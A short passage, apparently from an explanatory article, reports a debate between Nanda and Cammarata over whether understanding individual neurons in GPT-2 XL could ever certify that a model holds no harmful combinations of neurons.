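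Nanda's other objection is that researchers who understand part of what a neuron does may not be able to guarantee that they understand all of it. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could have a harmful role when it is active together with a neuron for something as innocent as socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups, so an examiner couldn't test every combination.

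Cammarata would reply that the combinations aren't independent. He argues that each neuron researchers understand limits the plausible explanations of the neurons connected to it, so the work gets easier as they understand more neurons. That could make harmful combinations much easier to find. To certify that a model has none, researchers would also have to show that the unexplained neurons and the secondary meanings of the explained ones don't matter. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper with more of the evidence is still to come.
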